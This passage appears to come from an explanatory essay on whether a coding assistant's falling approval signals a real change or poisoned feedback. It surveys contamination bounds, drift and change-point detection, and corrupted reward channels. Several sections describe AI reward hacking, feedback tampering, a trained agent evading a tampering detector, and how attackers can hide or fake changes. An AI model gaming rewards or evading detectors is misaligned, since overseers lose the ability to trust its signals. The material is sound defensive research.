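Their own detector held up much better. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct typical data and monitors trends in its reconstruction errors. An added component that limits the influence of extreme examples helped most against flipped labels, and another that models the noise helped most against false patterns. The design relies on the assumption that attacks come and go and make up a small share of the data, while a real change becomes more and more common. The attacks in these experiments fit that assumption, but a patient attacker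 could violate it.

Two more recent papers also suggest caution about alarms. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested attacks on a system that protects networks of connected devices and found that few of a standard detector's alarms coincided with actual poisoning. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them, so a developer who has tested only the classifier can't assume that the detector is safe.

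### The cost of following and the cost of waiting

If the developers follow corrupted feedback, the assistant absorbs the corruption. If they discount a real change, the assistant goes out of date. The two gains from the Kalman example show how these costs trade off when the approval rate drops by ten points and stays there for four weeks:

| | Gain of 0.62 | Gain of 0.095 |
|---|---|---|
| If the drop is real, points of real change still missed | 0.2 | 6.7 |
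| If the drop is corruption, points of false change absorbed | 9.8 | 3.3 |

Each column adds up to ten points, as it would for any gain, so changing the gain only moves error from one case to the other.

The best compromise depends on how likely each explanation is and how much each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that the drop is real, and suppose the cost of a mistake grows with the square of its size. If c_old is the cost of being out of date and c_bad the cost of absorbing corruption, the estimate should move by a fraction

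$$f = \frac{q\,c_{\text{old}}}{q\,c_{\text{old}} + (1-q)\,c_{\text{bad}}}$$

of the drop. If the explanations are equally likely but absorbing corruption costs four times as much, f is 0.2, a fall of two points. For the security of code that handles passwords, such caution seems sensible. For a framework whose old version no longer runs, being out of date may be the more expensive mistake. The formula doesn't supply q, which has to come from something other than the size of the drop.

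A learner can't always wait for better evidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this problem in fraud detection, where it can take a long time to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent. Poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone notices, and the evidence of the damage is in the same labels developers would normally use to check the model.

### Two theories of a reward that falls

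Researchers study the same dilemma in *bandit* problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees a reward only for the option it chose. The learner's *regret* is the total reward the best choices would have given minus the total it received.

Suppose the assistant can answer with either a small patch or a full rewrite, and users approve of 80% of patches and 70% of rewrites. Then the recorded approval for patches falls to 60%. The same log could come from two different settings. In a *non-stationary* bandit, the recorded rewards are accurate, so patches have become worse and switching to rewrites gains ten approvals per 100 sessions. In a *corrupted* bandit, someone has altered the records and users still approve of 80% of patches, so switching loses ten approvals per 100 sessions.

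The theories differ in how they define regret. In *CRIMED* (2023), for example, the learner receives corrupted observations, but its regret depends on the uncorrupted rewards.

Whether regret is measured by the true rewards or the corrupted ones matters less when there is little corruption. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), an adversary can see the learner's past choices but can alter the rewards by only a limited total amount, C. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that the two measures of regret differ by at most 2C. If C is 50 over 100,000 sessions, the choice hardly matters. But if a quarter of the approvals for patches disappear in every session's records, as in the example, C grows to about 20,000, and the two measures can lead to opposite decisions.

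Algorithms for changing environments can also run on corrupted rewards. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats corruption as a special case of change but notes that this gives weaker guarantees than methods designed for corruption. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) models both problems together, with rewards that change over time and a learner that sees only altered feedback. The learner can cope because it knows the rule that alters the feedback. For example, people may protect their privacy by giving a false answer with a known probability, and the learner can correct for that on average. The coding assistant's developers can't make the same correction for a hostile group because they don't know what rule the group is following.

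### When people's mistakes shrink over time

Honest users may at least get better at judging the work. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, asked whether this makes learning easier. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between two options, and an error of limited size distorts the difference in value that the user perceives. In comparison number t, the error can't exceed a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. A lower ρ means that the errors shrink faster. They proved that, in the worst case, the regret after T comparisons is at least of the order of

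$$d\,\max\{\sqrt{T},\ T^{\rho}\}$$

where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe an option. The √T is the price of learning from random choices even when users make no such errors, and T^ρ is the price of the errors. The larger of the two dominates.

After T = 10,000 comparisons, √T is 100. If ρ is 0.5 or less, the errors don't raise the regret bound. If ρ is 0.75, the largest possible error has shrunk to a tenth of its initial size, but T^ρ is 1,000, so the bound is ten times higher. If ρ is 1, the errors need not shrink, and regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of comparisons.

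The bound holds even if the learner knows ρ, probably because ρ limits the size of the errors but gives no information about their direction. When ρ is known, the algorithm from Cheng and colleagues nearly matches the bound. The bound is of the same order as existing bounds for arbitrary hostile corruption. They take this only as a hint that the two kinds of error are equally hard to handle, since the existing bounds come from somewhat different problems. The new bound also describes the worst case, so many real users may be easier to learn from.

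### Systems that keep learning after release

Many systems stop learning when developers release them, which protects them from corrupted feedback but lets them go out of date. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system should never stop learning if it still receives a usable reward after release. They say its situation keeps changing because its own actions alter the environment, outside conditions change, the designers revise their goals, and cases come up that training never covered.

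One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on users' responses every 1.5 to 2 hours, which led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted ones. Another example is Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders learns from each outcome and brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies before releasing it worldwide.

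Behdin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. One learner kept adjusting how hard it pushed, and they compared it with frozen copies of itself saved every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but on the rusting one they got worse as friction increased, while the learner kept its performance.

The simulation clearly shows the harm from being out of date, but it can't show the harm from learning from corrupted feedback, because the program calculates the reward directly from the pendulum's true position. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and apply their argument only where the reward "exists and can be trusted". They count clicks and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, which seems too generous. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks contributed to a sycophantic model, and Cursor's Composer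 model learned to exploit gaps in how Cursor recorded the model's failures.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, examine what happens when the feedback can't be trusted. In their model, a system learns from a long series of tasks, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its previous state. An attacker can alter the data for some tasks. The outcome depends on how often the attacks occur, how large they are and whether they push the data in a consistent direction:

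| Tasks attacked | Size of each attack | Consistent push? | Can the learner be sure of reaching the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | No |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| A fixed number, however long training lasts | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Yes, in a special case |

Their proof that small, frequent, consistent attacks defeat any such method uses a system that estimates a single number. The attacker adds the same amount, Δ, to the data for every task. If e_t is the average error after task t, and c_t is the weight the system gives to its previous estimate, then

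$$e_t = c_t\,e_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\,\Delta$$

The quantity 1 − c_t plays the role of the Kalman gain, and the system may choose a different value for every task. Whatever values it chooses, it ends up wrong by Δ under attack if it updates enough over time to remove its initial error, and otherwise it keeps some of that error even when nobody attacks.

Rare attacks are easier to handle, but they create what Hu and Duan call an attribution dilemma. A large update may come from a poisoned task that damages a good model, or from a clean task that repairs a model damaged earlier. Their check compares the last two updates after removing the influence of everything before them. If the result is much larger than usual, the system discards both updates and returns to its earlier state.

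They tested this on two sets of images, dividing each into 100 tasks and poisoning ten at random. The check caught every attack. On one set, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked system. Accuracy alone would have been a poor warning on that set, because it looked stable even when an unprotected system was attacked.

The theory behind the check assumes that the right answer never changes. If it did change, the first task after the change would differ sharply from the one before, and the system would probably discard it. Later tasks would be consistent with one another, so they should pass. An attack that starts one week and then shifts the feedback by the same amount every week would produce the same pattern. The check can protect the coding assistant from a single week of bad feedback, but it can't distinguish a lasting attack from a lasting change in what users need. The next section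 explains why, in some cases, no method that uses only the feedback can tell them apart.

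## Why corrupted feedback can look exactly like a changed world

The coding assistant's engineers could wait for more responses to check whether the fall in approvals is due to chance. But however many they collect, they can't tell from the responses whether users are less satisfied or hostile accounts are pulling the rate down.

### Two explanations for the same log

Suppose every response is honest and users now approve of only 70% of the assistant's work. Each new response then has a 0.70 probability of being an approval. The probability is the same if honest users still approve of 80% of the work but 12.5% of all responses come from accounts that reject everything, because 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70.

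Suppose a real change and an attack would each produce a 70% approval rate. If responses are independent, any particular sequence of 700 approvals and 300 rejections has a probability of 0.70⁷⁰⁰ × 0.30³⁰⁰ under both explanations. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one of them. An engineer who thought a real change twice as likely as an attack before seeing the log should still think it twice as likely afterwards, even if the log grows to a million responses.

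Collecting more responses doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a rate of 70%. It only makes the estimate of that rate more precise, reducing the standard error from about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 responses to about 0.05 with a million.

The engineers can still learn something about the true approval rates if they can put an upper limit on the contamination rate, ε. Hostile accounts might approve everything or reject everything, and they might have been active before the fall as well as after it. The table shows which true approval rates are possible for different limits.

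| Largest hostile share | True approval before (recorded as 80%) | True approval now (recorded as 70%) | Smallest possible real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79.6% to 81.6% | 69.4% to 71.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 78.9% to 84.2% | 68.4% to 73.7% | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 77.8% to 88.9% | 66.7% to 77.8% | None |
| 12.5% | 77.1% to 91.4% | 65.7% to 80.0% | None |

If at most 2% of responses are hostile, most of the fall must be real. If 10% are hostile, the whole fall could be fake, because honest users could have approved of 77.8% of the work throughout while the hostile group switched from approving everything to rejecting everything. The earlier figure of 12.5% was higher because it assumed that all the old responses were honest.

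### How large a difference contamination can hide

The same argument works for any kind of feedback. The contamination model described earlier, named after the statistician Peter Huber, mixes an honest distribution P with an attacker's distribution Q to give (1 − ε)P + εQ. Take two possible honest distributions, P₁ and P₂. Their *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For two approval rates, it is simply the difference between the rates. An attacker can make the two mixtures identical exactly when

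$$\text{TV}(P_1, P_2) \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

To see why, suppose first that the distance equals this limit. For each possible observation, take the larger of its probabilities under P₁ and P₂. These larger values add up to 1 + TV, because they contain all of P₁ plus every amount by which P₂ exceeds it. Multiplied by 1 − ε, they add up to 1 and so form a valid distribution. Whichever of P₁ and P₂ is true, the attacker can produce this distribution by supplying the observations that are more common under the other, which uses the attacker's whole share, ε. If the distance is below the limit, the attacker needs only part of that share and can fill the rest with the same observations in both cases.

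Beyond the limit, no choice of Q₁ and Q₂ can make the mixtures identical. If the mixtures are identical, then (1 − ε)(P₁ − P₂) = ε(Q₂ − Q₁). Q₁ and Q₂ can differ by at most 1 in the probability they assign to any event, so P₁ and P₂ can differ by at most ε/(1 − ε).

When hostile accounts supply 10% of the feedback (ε = 0.10), they can hide a difference of up to 11.1 percentage points, so true approval rates of 80% and about 68.9% should be able to look the same. If the hostile accounts reject everything, the 80% becomes 0.9 × 0.80 = 72%. If they approve everything, the 68.9% becomes 0.9 × 0.689 + 0.10, which is also about 72%. They can hide a difference of only about one point when ε is 1%, but any difference when ε is 50%.

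Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, turn this into a lower limit on the error of any estimator. The limit is of the order of whichever is larger, the error that would remain with clean data or the largest difference that contamination can hide. Only the first shrinks as data accumulate. For the average of readings that follow a bell curve, the squared error is of the order of

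$$\max\left(\frac{1}{n},\ \epsilon^2\right)$$

where n is the number of readings. Leaving out constants, extra data stop helping after about 100 readings if ε is 10%, and after about 10,000 if it is 1%. Contamination is harmless by this measure only if the number of false readings is no more than about √n, which is 32 in 1,000 but only 1,000 in a million. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the same limit as a theoretical impossibility, so a cleverer estimator wouldn't get around it.

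A low overall contamination rate can also be misleading. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 feedback responses a week, 40 of them about code that handles passwords, and hostile accounts supply 20 of those 40. Overall, ε is only 2%, but among the responses about passwords it is 50%, so these responses alone can't establish anything about the quality of that code. This probably helps explain why the 100 hostile ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* had an effect despite being so outnumbered.

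### Mirror worlds

A policy also chooses what to do, and its choices determine which feedback it gets. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the argument to this case. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states, its actions influence which state comes next, and each state gives a reward. They then add a corruption function, C, which turns the true reward of a state, R(s), into the observed one:

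$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes a real agent trained on a boat-racing game that learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Another example is an imaginary household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged everywhere else.

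As with the corrupted bandits in the previous section, regret here depends on true rewards. Everitt and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*, which states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Rewards run from 0 to 1. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first reverses this and then applies the original corruption. The observed rewards are therefore the same in both worlds, and a policy that sees only observed rewards behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The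 highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the policy's two regrets add up to

$$(M - G) + \big[(t - m) - (t - G)\big] = M - m$$

At least one of the two regrets must be half of M − m or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem, since that difference is the worst policy's regret.

For example, suppose small patches have a true reward of 0.8 per session and full rewrites have 0.3. In the mirror world, patches have 0.2 and rewrites 0.7. Over 100 sessions, the regrets are:

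| Policy | Regret in the original world | Regret in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|
| Always patch | 0 | 50 |
| Always rewrite | 50 | 0 |
| Half of each | 25 | 25 |

Mixing the two equally gives the best worst case, and it still has half the regret of the worst policy.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it allows every possible corruption. That includes the mirror world, where users want the code they seem to dislike and the feedback on every piece of work is reversed. Nobody running a coding assistant has to take that possibility seriously. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing all corruptions removes any connection between the observed and true rewards. The theorem proves that a learner needs some assumption about how the two are related, but not that the assumption has to be strong.

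### Why a careful Bayesian can still fail

Everitt and colleagues then assumed milder conditions. The designers know that some states are safe from corruption, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common among the risky states. They compared two Bayesian agents, which begin with a probability for each possible world and update those probabilities as they learn. One maximises expected observed reward. The other maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence.

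Both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. Even when q is only 2, for some sets of worlds each agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 − 1/N per step, where N is the number of risky states.

Suppose five risky states have observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the second agent, after visiting them all, estimates that the last is probably the best. In another permitted world, the true rewards of the first and last states are swapped, so the state that shows 1.0 is really worth 0.2. Only those two states are corrupt, and the agent sees the same rewards as before. It therefore makes the same choice, stays in the wrong state forever, and loses 0.8 per step, which is 1 − 1/5.

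This doesn't mean the second agent reasons badly. By definition, no other agent gets a higher true reward on average when each world is weighted by the probability the second agent gave it at the start. But the second agent can do very badly in a world it thought unlikely, because the feedback never corrects its initial guess. The engineers would be in a similar position if they began 90% sure that users' needs had changed. They would follow the rejections, and if they were wrong, further approvals and rejections wouldn't reveal the mistake.

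Everitt and colleagues point out that observed rewards are not always close to true ones in their own examples, since the boat gets a high score for a loop that is worth nothing. Assuming that the two are always close therefore doesn't avoid the problem in these cases. A more promising approach, discussed in the next section, is to let the agent learn about a state without having to be in it.

### Hidden, invented and misplaced changes

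Developers who monitor feedback over time also want to know when something changed. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, study an attacker who can contaminate a series of readings differently at every moment. The attacker can hide a real change, create a false one, or make a detector less accurate about when a real change happened.

Let κ be the size of the smallest jump in the honest average, σ the standard deviation of honest readings and L the shortest stretch between changes, in a series of n readings. Leaving out constants, the boundary between success and failure is

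$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma} \approx \sqrt{\max\left(\epsilon,\ \frac{\log n}{L}\right)}$$

Below the boundary, no method can reliably locate the changes, because every method has a case where its average error is at least an eighth of the length of the series. Far enough above the boundary, Li and Yu's algorithm very probably finds the right number of changes and places each one close to where it happened.

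The term log(n)/L is there even when the data are clean, and it shrinks as the stretches between changes get longer. The contamination term doesn't shrink. For a series of a million readings, the formula gives these values for the smallest detectable jump, in standard deviations:

| Readings between changes | No contamination | 1% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
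| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Taking a hundred times as many readings makes it possible to detect a jump a tenth as large if none of the readings are contaminated, but it doesn't help detect smaller jumps if 5% of them are.

Part of the proof uses pairs of worlds that produce identical data. To adapt its construction to the coding assistant, suppose users report how many hours they spent repairing its code, and an attacker can submit a tenth of the reports. At first, honest users never need to repair anything, and the attacker always reports 10 hours. After a change, a tenth of honest users need 10 hours each, which raises the honest average from zero to one hour, and the attacker copies the mix of honest reports. Both before and after the change, 90% of all reports are zero and 10% are 10 hours, so the log would look the same if the change had come in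 the first week, in the last week or not at all.

This trick needs rare but extreme readings, and a click on "approve" or "reject" can't be extreme. An attacker who controls 1% of approvals can therefore hide a difference of only about one point. If the readings had the same standard deviation but no limit on their size, the attacker could hide a difference of about four points.

When the jump is large enough, a careful method can detect a change that the ordinary average misses completely. In one of Li and Yu's artificial examples, the average honest reading rises from 0 to 1.5, while a fifth of all readings are false. The false readings are 3.75 before the change and −2.25 after it, so the overall average stays at 0.75 even though four-fifths of the readings have clearly moved. Their method splits each batch of readings at random into two halves. It finds the shortest interval that contains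 most of one half, then averages the readings from the other half that fall inside that interval. It does this for the stretches before and after each moment and looks for large differences between the two averages. The method remained reasonably accurate in simulations of this kind of attack, while competing methods consistently found the wrong number of changes when contamination was high and the jump was small.

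Li and Yu also tested their method on daily air-pollution readings from Beijing between April 2017 and February 2021. On the original data, their method and two competitors each found two changes. They then altered 100 of the first 1,000 readings and 50 of the rest, giving the two groups different false values. Both competitors missed the two original changes and reported a false one in January 2020, when the false values switched. The new method still found the original two. This shows that detection can survive an attack, although the researchers tested only one attack on these data and designed it themselves. The protection also has a drawback, since in simulations the new method generally located changes less precisely than the competitors did when they worked at all.

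The basic version of the algorithm needs ε as an input. Li and Yu note that nobody can estimate ε from the data without restricting the form contamination can take, and their automatic version does this by assuming honest readings follow a bell curve. For the coding assistant, a limit on the hostile share would similarly have to come from something other than the approvals.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that commonly used detectors miss certain patterns of real change. A different detector might catch those patterns, but no detector can catch a change that leaves the data exactly as they were.

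### How long a detector has to wait

In live monitoring, the delay before an alarm also matters. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, work out how long this delay must be when the probability of ever raising a false alarm can't exceed α. The table gives their result for honest readings that occasionally take extreme values. κ is the size of the jump relative to the usual spread of honest readings, Δ is the number of readings before the change, and a higher v means extreme readings are rarer. The last column assumes v = 4, ε = 1%, α = 1% and Δ = 10,000. The formulas leave out constants, so the numbers in that column are useful only for comparison with one another.

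| Size of the jump | Delay is of the order of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below ε^(1−1/v) or 1/√Δ | No reliable detection | κ = 0.005: possibly never |
| From there up to 1 | log(Δ/α) / κ² | κ = 0.1: 1,400 readings |
| From 1 up to ε^(−1/v) | log(Δ/α) / (v log κ) | κ = 2: 5 readings |
| Above ε^(−1/v) | log(Δ/α) / log(1/ε) | κ = 10: 3 readings |

A jump can be too small to detect for two reasons. If it comes soon after monitoring begins, the detector may have too few earlier readings for comparison, even when the data are clean, and more readings before the change would solve that problem. If the contamination rate is too high for the size of the jump, waiting doesn't help. Tang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any detector that keeps its false-alarm probability within a limit α then has a probability of at least 1 − α of never raising an alarm, which is at least 95% when α is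 5%. This happens because the attacker can make the data after a change match the data from a world where nothing changed, and in that world the detector must almost always stay silent.

Above that level, the delay at first follows the usual pattern, in which a jump half as large takes four times as long to detect. Once jumps are very large, making them larger no longer shortens the delay. Any single extreme reading could be false, so the detector has to wait until it has seen too many for all of them to plausibly be false. If one reading in a hundred may be false, the chance of three false ones in a row is one in a million, which matches the three readings in the table.

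Tang and colleagues also provide a detector whose delay nearly matches these limits. Using it requires knowing ε and how rare extreme honest readings are, and its guarantees apply only when ε is below 9%.

### When the product changes its own feedback

A third possible explanation for the fall in approvals is that the company itself made the assistant worse. To check this, the engineers gave a random group of users the previous version, and its approval had also fallen to 70%. That makes the latest model update an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out anything that affects both versions.

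Something similar happened at Anthropic in spring 2026, when users complained that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. In early March, the company reduced how much the models reasoned by default. In late March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. In mid-April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

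The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use initially reproduced the problems. All three changes affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models inside Claude Code might have shown both getting worse.

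The complaints were accurate, as they would be if users' needs had changed, but the right response was different. Retraining a model on such complaints would at best teach it to work around a fault in the product. Once engineers fixed the fault, the model would still be adapted to a problem that no longer existed.

An earlier case shows how accurate complaints can resemble an attack. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025. One initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Even if every misrouted request had turned an approval into a rejection, the approval rate would have fallen by only 0.8 points, less than it can move by chance among 1,000 users. After a routine change in late August, the misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour. The system also tended to send the same user back to the same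 server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

A few accounts that keep rejecting work everyone else likes are also what a developer would expect from a hostile campaign. A filter like the one described earlier that removes users who often disagree with the majority could have thrown away the most useful complaints.

Approval can fall just because users bring harder tasks, which they may do because the assistant has done well. Suppose users approve of 90% of its work on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, and 80% of tasks are easy. The overall approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. If the share of easy tasks drops to 60%, it becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. A random group of users given the previous version would bring the same harder tasks, so its approval rate could fall too.

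In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call a change that a model causes in its own future data *performative drift*, and any other change *intrinsic drift*. Performative drift can make the pattern a model acts on more common, as when a lender approves one kind of application and attracts more of them, or less common, as when a spam filter blocks one kind of message and spammers switch to another.

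They tested two standard detectors on simulated data in which correct predictions attracted more of the same kind of input. The first monitors the inputs, and it usually detected drift caused by the model but couldn't identify the cause. The second monitors the model's errors, and it missed the drift in every test because this kind of loop can lower a model's error rate. A company that watches only for falling approval could similarly fail to notice that its assistant is gradually driving away critics and keeping the users who already like it.

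### How the explanations mix

The three explanations can all be true at once. Suppose a change in users' needs lowers honest approval from 80% to 76%, and a product bug lowers it further to 73%. If 4.1% of responses are also hostile rejections, the recorded rate is 0.959 × 73%, or 70% again.

| Explanation | Honest approval | Hostile rejections | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' needs changed | 70% | None | Learn from the rejections |
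| The product got worse | 70% | None | Find and fix the fault |
| Hostile accounts | 80% | 12.5% | Discount the hostile responses |
| Some of each | 73% | 4.1% | A different response to each part |

Knowing that few accounts are hostile would rule out the third explanation, but it wouldn't help the engineers choose between the first two.

A real change can also lead to corrupted feedback. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that attackers respond to the classifier they face, whereas most drift detectors assume that the data changes independently of the classifier. Users of the coding assistant could respond to it in a similar way. If an update drops support for a framework, people who rely on that framework will accurately reject the resulting code. Some of them may also start rejecting everything in protest. The update would then have caused both the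 accurate and the false rejections, and both would come from the same people.

Recording more than the verdict may help distinguish corrupted feedback from a changed world. Barboza (2026) observes in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of drift cover any change in the combined distribution of inputs and outcomes, without specifying which part of the underlying process changed. In experiments with simulated data, changes with different causes left different patterns. A single approval rate can't show such patterns, but a log that also included task type, product version and account age might.

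Gower-Winter and colleagues instead test for the model's influence by experiment. For some inputs, their method replaces the model's predictions with preset labels, one for each of two groups, and swaps the labels on a schedule. It then checks whether the mix of incoming data changes with the swaps. An outside change is unlikely to follow that schedule, so a match suggests that the predictions are causing the drift.

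In simulations, the method reliably found strong feedback loops, and it coped well with intrinsic drift unless sudden changes came faster than the swaps. When there was no loop, it still reported one in up to 20% of runs. It also failed on a set of credit-card transactions in which fraud was very rare, and the researchers had no real data with a known feedback loop to test it on. The method is harder to use once a loop has settled, because the data have stopped changing. It also requires deliberately giving some wrong predictions, which for the coding assistant would mean giving some users worse code.

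## What extra evidence can separate a changed world from a corrupted signal

To tell whether the world has changed or the signal is corrupt, the engineers need evidence that would differ between the two cases, which a longer log of approvals and rejections can't provide. One kind is a *trusted anchor*, a small set of observations they know to be uncorrupted and can compare with the rest. They can also ask about the same work in another way, show people old work again, or wait to see what happens to the code.

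### Observing one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a corrupt state shows too high a reward, the agent never gets evidence that the reading is wrong. The household robot in the earlier example learns about the shower only from a sensor that short-circuits there. If it could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be showering, the short circuit wouldn't affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback, because the agent can be in one state and receive a reward reading for another.

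Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. Readings taken in a corrupt state may be wrong, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| Kind of feedback | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

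At most one of the two states can give a wrong reading. With ordinary feedback, the agent can therefore rule out only (1, 0), which would make both readings wrong. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out every answer except (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both states had given a wrong reading.

Two observers are enough here only because they agree. If the readings taken in state 2 had put both states at 1, one observer would be wrong about state 1 and the agent couldn't tell which. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards if it can read each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. With 2q + 1 readings, at most q are wrong, so the majority is right. If q is 1, that takes three observers. Under this condition, average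 regret shrinks to zero for the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward, which could previously lose almost everything at every step.

The limit on q is essential. Without it, every state could be corrupt in the same way, and the no-free-lunch theorem would apply again.

The coding assistant's engineers could treat different ways of collecting opinions as their observers, such as the approval box, an emailed survey and a panel of paid reviewers. If all three cover the same work and at most one is corrupt, the majority answer is right. The assumption that at most one is corrupt fits faults that depend on where the agent gets its reading, such as a broken sensor or a misplaced button. But it fits mistaken beliefs much less well, because a user misled by the assistant's summary will probably give the same wrong answer in the survey as in the approval box. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge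 that supervisors' own misjudgements need different assumptions.

### Rating an action that the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns a version of this idea into a training method. At each step, the policy independently picks two actions, a and k. The agent carries out a, and a supervisor rates k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the rating. If a tampers with the feedback, it changes the rating of k, which was picked independently, so a earns no credit for the tampering.

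Let δ(k) be the supervisor's real approval of k and c the amount that a adds to the recorded rating. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

where ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The tampering therefore drops out on average.

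The method was tested in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can tamper with the feedback by pushing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered in 78% of episodes and had an average task score of 1.0. Training it on approval of the action it had just taken lowered tampering to 18%, and decoupling lowered it further to 6%, with a score of 13.7. For comparison, an agent that could not alter its rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and scored 14.8. Approval therefore accounted for most of the drop in tampering, probably because the supervisor rates each action on its overall merits and the agent gains nothing by setting up later chances to tamper.

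Penalising tampering directly did not work. The researchers trained a detector that caught nearly all tampering by an ordinary agent, but an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the rating of every possible k by the same amount. A hostile group that rejects only one kind of code breaks that assumption. The supervisor also has to judge an action that nobody carried out. In the experiment this was easy, because the "supervisor" was a network trained on the true rewards. A user of the coding assistant would have to rate a patch without running it. This would stop the patch from hiding its own errors, but the user would have less evidence for the rating.

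### Settling for a good score

An agent without a second source of readings can still reduce its risk by not chasing the highest score. *Quantilisation* means choosing at random among all the options whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 states, at most ten of them are corrupt, and high true rewards are as common as in Everitt and colleagues' earlier assumptions. With a threshold of 0.968, at least 316 states qualify. Even if all ten corrupt states are among them and worth nothing, the agent picks one of those only about 3% of the time, and the other states are worth at least 0.968. In general, with N states, the average regret per step is at most

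$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

which is about 0.06 in this example, compared with nearly 1 for the Bayesian agents. But if a quarter of the states may be corrupt, the bound rises to 0.75, so quantilisation is mainly a protection against rare errors. It also doesn't reveal which states are corrupt.

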